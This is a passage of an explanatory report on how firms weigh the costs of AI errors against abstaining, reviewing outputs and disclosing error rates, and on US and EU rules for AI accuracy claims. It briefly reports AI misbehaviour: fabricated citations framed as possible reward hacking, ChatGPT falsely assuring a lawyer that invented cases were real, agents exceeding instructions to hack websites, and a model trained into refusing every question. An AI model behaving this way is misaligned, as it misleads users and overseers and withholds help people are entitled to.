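The penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but also reduced right answers by about 25 points. The most cautious model is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

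A language model can abstain by producing the words "I don't know", and the models in the table learned when to do so. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues instead that incentives can't solve the problem, because a model always has to produce a next word and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. A more serious limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question. The model then has to judge the stakes itself, which open rubrics don't test. The three categories of right, wrong and abstained also leave out hedged answers such as "probably 2019".

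### The same calculation with a firm's own costs

A firm can replace the points with money. Suppose that passing a case to a person costs *R* and that a wrong answer costs *E*. If the system's answer has a probability *p* of being right, using it costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. Using it is cheaper than passing the case on when

*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers when a branch is open. A wrong answer wastes a trip and costs the shop $20 in refunds and goodwill, while a reply from staff costs $5. The threshold for answering is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. This matches a penalty of 3 in the scoring rule, because a wrong answer costs $15 more than a staff reply, three times the $5 that a right answer saves.

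A bank's customer might ask whether missing a payment could put their home at risk. If a wrong answer costs $5,000 on average and an adviser's time costs $25, the threshold is 99.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of 199. The bank would struggle to show that its system meets this standard, because it would have to check about 600 such answers without finding an error.

Advisers also make mistakes, and if they are wrong in a share *h* of cases, the threshold falls to 1 − *h* − *R*/*E*. If the bank's advisers are wrong 1% of the time, its threshold is 98.5%.

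When nobody is available to take a case, the system must either answer or leave the customer without an answer. If a right answer is worth *V*, the system should answer when *p* > *E*/(*E* + *V*). The cost *E* should include the customer's loss as well as the firm's. A bank that counts only its own expenses will set the threshold too low, and its customers will bear losses from the additional wrong answers.

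### Error rate against share of cases answered

To apply a threshold, a firm needs a confidence score for each case and a sample of cases with known answers. It sorts the sample from most to least confident and calculates the error rate as it moves down the list. Plotting that rate against the share of cases answered gives a curve that usually rises, because the least certain cases come last. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 cases.

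| System's confidence | Cases | Wrong | Share answered down to this level | Error rate among all those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 500 | 10 (2%) | 50% | 2.0% |
| 85–95% | 200 | 20 (10%) | 70% | 4.3% |
| 70–85% | 200 | 40 (20%) | 90% | 7.8% |
| Below 70% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100% | 12.0% |

The shop, which can accept one wrong answer in four, should let its chatbot answer the first three groups and pass the last to a person. The bank can't use any of the four groups, although a narrower group at the top might qualify.

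A firm that requires 95% accuracy would do better to pass the second group to its staff, because one in ten of that group's answers is wrong. The average in the last column could mislead the firm into automating the first two groups, because their combined error rate is only 4.3%.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues against judging a system by the share of questions it answers without also reporting its error rate. Error rates should likewise be reported with the share of questions answered. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained to avoid claims that retrieved documents contradicted abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, which means about 60% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

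Settings that work for one model may fail for another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded two small models for abstaining on medical exam questions. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, while it said "I don't know" to 41%. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question.

A confidence threshold works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 and passing a case to a person costs $100, so the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. If it reports 95% confidence for a group of cases, answering them appears to cost an average of $50 each. But if only 80% of those answers are right, the actual average is $200, twice the cost of using a person.

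The firm can correct overconfidence if higher scores still mean better answers. For example, if it checks a sample and finds that answers scored 95% are right only 80% of the time, it can lower those scores to 80%. Adjustment doesn't help when the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Passing half of the cases to a person then halves the system's workload without lowering its error rate on the cases it keeps. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts that a system will be as confident in certain falsehoods as it is in facts. A correction can also stop working after a distribution shift.

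### Confidence from repeated answers

Many commercial models don't give users a usable confidence score, so firms often estimate one by asking the same question several times. The answer tends to stay the same when the model has learned the fact and is more likely to change when the model is guessing. The two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested is a simple version of this method. The table shows its effect on SimpleQA under ordinary scoring, with the figures for wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

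| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The trade is worthwhile for all four models if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. It takes three requests to the model instead of one.

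The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, so a popular misconception or an outdated fee will usually pass the check. About a third of the wrong answers passed for three of the models, and two thirds passed for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had abstained more to begin with, so it may have had fewer unstable guesses to remove.

When one model abstains, a firm can also send the question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with mathematics problems, starting with the model that abstained most and moving to models that abstained progressively less. They reached 90% accuracy with an average of 1.58 requests per problem. But the last model had learned to answer everything, so the remaining problems got wrong answers rather than abstentions. When errors could do serious harm, the chain should end with a person.

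### Retrieval and checking claims against sources

Retrieval roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate in the HalluHard tests, but it still fails when the search finds the wrong document or the model misdescribes the right one. A firm can make the search less likely to find the wrong document by keeping only the current version of each policy in the collection. It can also have the system abstain when the search finds nothing.

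In a separate step after the system answers, a person or program compares each claim with its source and blocks or flags any that the source doesn't support. Asking a model to cite its sources is no substitute for this check and may increase fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some had only been pretrained, and others had also been trained to follow instructions. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated ones in the instruction-trained models, and the change was 47.8 percentage points greater than in the models that had only been pretrained. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

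Naboulsi suggests that training may reward answers that look well sourced, since a grader who doesn't open the sources can't tell a real citation from an invented one. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. They were also smaller than the leading commercial models.

Asking the model to confirm its sources isn't a reliable check. According to *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a Korean column on AI and law, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, but he didn't look them up.

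Automatic checkers catch many errors but not all. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a firm combines checkers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms for a checker of AI research papers. The checker found 60% of planted mistakes, and in a separate sample people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported.

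All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. *From Process to Evidence* explains why omissions are hard to catch in legal work. A reader can look up a citation, but nothing on the page points to a ruling the system left out, so the reader can find it only by redoing the research. If omissions are the main danger, checking may take as much work as the system saves.

The amount of checking should depend on how long it takes and how much time it is likely to save. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts against company accounts. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes, and each missed error as 10 hours. One lookup caught 32% of planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. All nine lookups take 27 minutes, so they are better than no check when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. But a single lookup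 is the best option when between about 1.6% and 5.9% of drafts do. These cutoffs are rough because each catch rate comes from only 25 flawed drafts.

### Rules for excluded topics

A firm can also block its system from answering certain questions, such as those about suicide, legal deadlines or an individual's debts. A filter checks each question before it reaches the model and sends the excluded ones to a person. Because the filter doesn't depend on the model's confidence, it is useful when a confident error would be disastrous.

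Models follow a clear rule more easily than an instruction to weigh risks. In the tests in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a plain instruction to abstain when evidence was inadequate alone reduced the hallucination rate of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to zero. The tests had at most 100 questions and provide little evidence of how well a filter recognises a topic.

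These systems usually fail because they don't recognize which questions they should decline or pass to a person. A filter for debt advice may catch "I can't repay my loan" but miss "What happens if I skip March?" A broader filter would catch both but also block many harmless questions, which raises staff costs. The firm should test its rules with real questions in customers' own words. It should also test the finished product, because the developer interface may lack safeguards found in the vendor's chatbot.

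### Human review as a measured control

People who review AI output miss errors too, though many firms treat their approval as the final safeguard. In one experiment, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the doctors missed the error in each, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, whereas model graders are much worse at catching omissions.

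Experiments on automation bias show that wrong advice can also worsen people's own judgement. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

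Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The group whose suggestions had no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while the group given planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The drop on the flawed cases was probably larger, because the second group's average also includes three cases without planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

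The way a system presents its advice has some effect on how well doctors perform. In a later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a radiology experiment in which doctors did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses.

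Review also works better when reviewers can see the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps reviewers decide whether a debt collection case meets the legal requirements and that cites the relevant documents. The tool raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and cut review time by over 25%. On one requirement, the balance of the debt, reviewers made 62% fewer errors. Some errors are easier to notice than others. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one confabulation in 50 AI drafts, a record of a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

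Review takes time even when it works. After a study of 146,000 patient conversations, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warned that errors in AI drafts can cancel out the time the drafts save. One of the researchers told Today's Hospitalist, in *Writing patient messages with AI time saver or time drain*, that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend longer on it than on writing a new one. The review time counted in *R* therefore rises as the system gets worse.

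### From false outputs to wrong decisions

A firm that knows what share of false outputs its reviewers catch can estimate how many lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a system handles 10,000 decisions and 3% of its outputs, or 300, are false. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 90 remain. If half of those change the outcome, the firm makes 45 wrong decisions, or 0.45% of the total.

| Share of false outputs caught | False outputs left | Wrong decisions |
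|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 |
| 30% | 210 | 105 |
| 70% | 90 | 45 |
| 90% | 30 | 15 |

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and the doctors who reviewed patient messages caught a much smaller share of errors. At a catch rate of 30%, the firm would make 105 wrong decisions. If its staff made 100 without AI, the system would reduce wrong decisions at a 70% catch rate but slightly increase them at 30%.

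Reviewers can also change correct outputs. If they change 1% of the 9,700 correct outputs, and half of those changes affect the outcome, they add about 49 wrong decisions. That is more than the 45 they failed to prevent, so a firm has to measure both kinds of mistake.

Reviewing every output may not be the best use of staff time. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours. Suppose the least confident fifth of the outputs contains 60% of the false ones. Reviewing only that fifth takes 100 hours, catches 126 false outputs and leaves 87 wrong decisions. Reviewing the rest would take another 400 hours and prevent 42 of those wrong decisions. Spending nearly ten hours to prevent one wrong decision is reasonable for mortgage refusals but excessive for opening hours.

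*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) also varies the share of errors that people correct. It simulates a system that flags likely payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When reviewers check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if reviewers correct 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 reach it if they correct all of them.

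Catch rates from experiments may not apply to ordinary work. In the studies of doctors, between 22% and 50% of the AI outputs contained planted errors. A reviewer who sees errors in only 3% of outputs may become less watchful. A firm can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by mixing known errors into their normal work, provided that it removes any they miss before they reach a customer.

### Assessing a proposed use

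A firm considering a new use can order the steps to rule out bad ideas before spending much on them.

1. Describe the decision, the worst plausible error and who would suffer from it. If nobody could notice or reverse a severe error in time, the system shouldn't decide alone.
2. Check that the training data or the documents for retrieval cover the cases, including those of small groups.
3. Estimate the costs of an error and of a person's time, and calculate the threshold.
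4. Measure the error rates of the system and of current staff on the same cases, and see what share of cases meets the threshold.
5. Add controls, starting with the cheapest, and measure what each one catches after the others have run. Two controls that miss the same errors are worth little more than one.
6. Place human review where an error would turn into a loss. 정 names messages to outsiders, decisions about rights and payments as examples, and recommends full checks there and samples for internal papers. Reviewers need the authority to reject an output and enough time to open the sources.
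7. Calculate the remaining wrong decisions, compare them with the number staff would make alone, and set an error rate at which the firm will switch the system off.

A firm should leave a decision to people if too few cases meet the threshold for the system to be useful, if checking an output properly means doing the work again, or if the firm can't gather enough evidence that the error rate is low enough. For example, a firm that has 500 cases a year and needs an error rate below one in 1,000 would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors, which would take six years. It could still use the system for less risky work, such as finding documents for the person who decides.

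NIST's guidance addresses many of the same points. The AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, and show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system can fail safely when it goes beyond what it knows. The Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, recommends checking sources and citations before and after launch, setting minimum performance levels for deployment, and defining in advance when to deactivate a system. It also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests.

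The main difference is that NIST doesn't prescribe a level of acceptable risk or a formula for finding one. Both a hospital and a shop can therefore use the guidance, but a firm could follow every recommendation and still set a threshold far too low for the harm its errors cause. With the cost calculation, anyone who doubts the threshold can ask what the firm assumed an error would cost.

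## What firms tell customers and the people a decision affects

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General said a state investigation had found the figure "likely inaccurate". At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company their patients' data in real time.

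Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided who was right, because the case ended in an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the state. According to Healthcare Dive, the company clarified that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

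The advertised numbers were hard to interpret even if they were correct. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces gave a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% as well as the severe rate of less than one per 100,000. The two rates are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions to know whether "critical" and "severe" meant different things. In an earlier announcement marking its first million summaries, Pieces said it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even if a perfect check of all million summaries had found no severe errors, it would have shown only that the rate was below about three per million, by the 3/*n* rule.

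The settlement lasts five years and doesn't set a maximum error rate. If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it has to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result. It also has to give all current and future customers documents that cover:

- the types of data and models it used in training
- the product's purpose, and the training that users need
- known or reasonably knowable limits, including risks to patients from inaccurate output
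- misuses that make inaccurate output or harm more likely
- what users need to know to understand each type of output and watch for patterns of error

Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state can end the agreement after one year if asked. Until it ends, Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code makes a breach prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the company shows otherwise.

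These terms give hospitals much more information than the advertisement did, but they don't require anyone to inform the patients. Most of the rules below make the same distinction between the customer who buys a system and the person it is used to assess.

### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI. A gap in training data led to its case against Workado, which sold a program that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the program was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, while a coin toss would average 50%.

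Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic text. A student's essay and a shop's product description differ in vocabulary and structure, so customers who used the detector on product descriptions would have faced a distribution shift they had no way to see.

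The FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado couldn't substantiate it when it was made (Federal Register, 2025), so the complaint didn't depend on proving the true accuracy. A firm therefore needs evidence for an accuracy figure before advertising it. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports for four years.

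The FTC also settled with Evolv Technologies, which sells AI security scanners, over allegedly false claims. The order bars unsupported claims about weapons detection and false alarm rates, among other things, and gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, according to Everything-PR. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The right to cancel matters because correcting an advertisement does little to help a school that has already bought a scanner because of a wrong number.

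Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do but has cut back cases about the capabilities themselves. In December 2025, for example, it set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of a writing tool. Mondaq reports that the order had rested on the possibility of people using the tool for fraud.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the law against deception applies to companies that market AI systems. The FTC assumes that people expect accurate output unless a company tells them otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal may deceive them. The law firm Steptoe points out that the proposal doesn't treat inaccurate answers or hallucinations alone as violations. The firm adds that a clear and prominent disclosure could change what customers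 reasonably expect, but a general disclaimer probably couldn't.

### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

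The inquiry may have little to do with hallucination. As background, the Associated Press describes several cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. The agency has brought cases over accuracy claims before, so its request for marketing materials could still lead it to examine such claims. It hasn't announced any findings, so firms can't yet tell from the inquiry what they have to tell customers.

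### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

In the US, a firm can avoid having to defend an accuracy figure by not publishing one. The EU's AI Act removes that option for high-risk systems. These include systems that score individuals' credit, select job applicants or triage emergency patients, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 10 requires developers to identify gaps or shortcomings in their data that would prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the places where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. A lender whose records contain 19,800 salaried borrowers and 200 self-employed ones would have to consider whether 200 are enough.

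Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no number, which is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices. The developer must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. A developer that knows its model is poor at ranking patients after admission couldn't report only the higher figure for all emergency department patients.

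The deployer receives the instructions and, under Article 26, must follow them, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A refused borrower might learn that the lender relied on a score and that a short employment history lowered it. The article does not entitle the borrower to the score's error rate, though the lender must have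 received it.

These duties will take effect later than the EU first planned. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most customer-service chatbots won't count as high-risk, so their developers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

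### False statements about individuals

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers one kind of hallucination, false statements about people. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can also demand a correction, and the organisation must usually answer within a month.

Personal details are hard to correct in a language model because it has no single field for a date of birth that a firm could overwrite, as a bank can in a customer's record. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly.

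In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of children. Later versions of ChatGPT, which could search the web, stopped repeating the story, though noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

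In 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national data protection regulators, examined ChatGPT. It found that telling users about the output's limited reliability is helpful but doesn't satisfy the legal duty of accuracy. It's less clear what would. A strict reading of the duty would make any general-purpose model unlawful as soon as it got one person's birthday wrong, but the law requires only reasonable steps.

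The GDPR also gives people rights over automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A mathematical formula would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that a firm might show how different personal data would have changed the result. This right already applies, unlike the high-risk rules.

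### Refused applicants in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the required score isn't specific enough, and the rule makes no exception for complicated models. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the name of the credit bureau, the score, a free copy of the report and a way to dispute errors in it.

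These notices work better for wrong data than for missing data. Someone who finds another person's unpaid loan in their file can have it removed. But someone with one credit card has no mistake to dispute. They may learn, correctly, that a short credit history lowered their score, without learning that scores are less accurate for people with few accounts.

Colorado's new law goes further than the credit rules in some ways, but it is narrower than the law it replaces, a broad AI Act that the state passed in 2024 and never put into effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

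Colorado's new law drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The remaining requirements mostly concern individual cases. They include disclosures to consumers, explanations after an adverse outcome, rights to correct data and meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). These help people who know enough to object. An impact assessment might have found errors that no individual could see, such as a score that is too high for everyone in a small group.

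The change also weakens the FTC's argument that state laws may force companies to deceive their customers. According to Steptoe, the July proposal cites Colorado's AI Act as requiring companies to avoid output that could lead to unequal effects. By then Colorado had replaced that law and removed the duty.

California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027 to firms that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care. Firms must give notice before using it, explain on request how it reached a result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A firm can avoid them if someone who understands the output reviews it, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's wording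 is broader because it covers technology that materially influences a decision, which a score can do even when a person makes the decision.

California's exemption relies heavily on human review. In the experiment with patient messages, most of the doctors missed each planted error, although they had the knowledge and authority to correct the drafts. A reviewer can therefore meet every condition in the rule and still catch few mistakes. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws, so many loan applicants will depend on the federal notices.

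### Rules that don't reach the customer

US bank regulators have long expected banks to test their models, but their guidance covers banks' own controls and doesn't tell banks to give customers the results. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced guidance from 2011, as set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

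The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the three regulators, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the bulletin as quoted by American Banker. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that banks must still manage those models under the general expectations for all their activities, and that the regulators planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models.

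State laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models, don't fill this gap either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. California's law covers events such as deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. Neither law would require a developer to report that its chatbot gave thousands of customers the wrong refund deadline, even though the error would cause real losses.

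The table compares who receives information under the main rules, and whether it includes an error rate.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they learn | Error rate included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces settlement | Hospitals | Limits, risks, training data, meaning of any advertised metric | Only if Pieces advertises one |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Deployers | Accuracy, metric and known limits | Yes |
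| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US credit law | Refused applicants | Specific reasons | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consumers | Use of the technology and an explanation of an adverse outcome | Not among the listed duties |

Applicants usually can't do much with an overall error rate, so the reasons for an ordinary refusal may be more useful to them. But if the system is wrong about one in seven people like them, knowing this would help them decide whether to ask for human review.

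### Whether warnings change what people do

Even when a firm warns people, the warning may have little effect. Steptoe reports that the FTC's July proposal cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept AI output without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Many of those answers may be right or not worth checking, but a firm still can't assume that its customers will catch its mistakes.

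Most chatbots carry a generic warning, such as a line under the text box saying that the system can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues tested a warning on 419 people who rated genuine and hallucinated answers. The warning made them better at detecting hallucinations without significantly reducing their belief in the genuine answers. But the participants had been asked to rate accuracy. The warning may work less well on a customer who is trying to find out whether a flight is refundable and may have seen the same warning many times.

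Bo, Wan and Anderson had less favourable results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Four hundred people answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and others got advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the advice. A warning can leave people no better off if it also makes them reject good advice.

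The way an AI system words its uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people relying less on wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

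Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help readers only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, so a model that adds them to every answer doesn't help. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

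*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) directly compared general and specific warnings about false news. Some people saw a general warning about misleading articles, and others saw labels on particular false headlines. The general warning reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The specific labels worked better, and "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed". Unlike those headlines, AI answers have usually not been checked in advance, so a firm can label them only as risky.

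A specific warning can be more useful than a generic one. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a customer is willing to check 20. With a generic warning, the customer doesn't know which answers to check and will find about two errors. If the firm can flag 20 answers that contain six of the errors, the customer can find all six by checking those. The firm could base the flags on the system's confidence or on the topics where it has little data.

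The four errors in the other 80 answers could then become more dangerous. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind. A firm should therefore also keep a general warning, and test whether customers assume that unflagged answers are correct.

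The closest evidence that specific warnings help in professional work is the trial in which doctors scored higher when they saw a green, amber or red light for each case. Those doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the lights.

### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure should let customers judge how likely an answer is to be wrong and what they could lose if it is. The example below is for an invented company, Marlow Home Insurance, whose chatbot answers policyholders' questions.

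| Item | What Marlow tells its customers |
|---|---|
| Task | Our assistant answers questions about what your home policy covers. It doesn't decide claims. |
| Error rate | In our latest test, 46 of 2,000 answers (2.3%) contained a false or unsupported statement or left out an important exclusion. The true rate is probably between 1.7% and 3.1%. |
| Sample | We picked the answers at random from those customers received in September and October 2026. Two claims specialists compared each answer with the customer's policy. |
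| Severity | Nine of the 2,000 answers could have cost a customer money, for example by saying that a policy covered flood damage when it didn't. |
| Weak areas | The assistant is less reliable about homes rented to guests, because we insure few of them. Of 120 answers about these homes, 11 were wrong. |
| Checks | A program blocks answers that it can't match to your policy. The error rate above is for answers that passed this check. Our staff check another 300 answers each month. |
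| Correction | Choose "Report this answer" or call us, and an adviser will reply within two working days. If a wrong answer cost you money, we will review your case. |

The error rate is calculated per answer, because customers read answers. Omissions count as errors, since an answer that leaves out an exclusion can cost as much as one that invents a benefit. The figure for homes rented to guests is rough, with a 95% interval of about 5–16%, but even the low end is higher than the overall rate.

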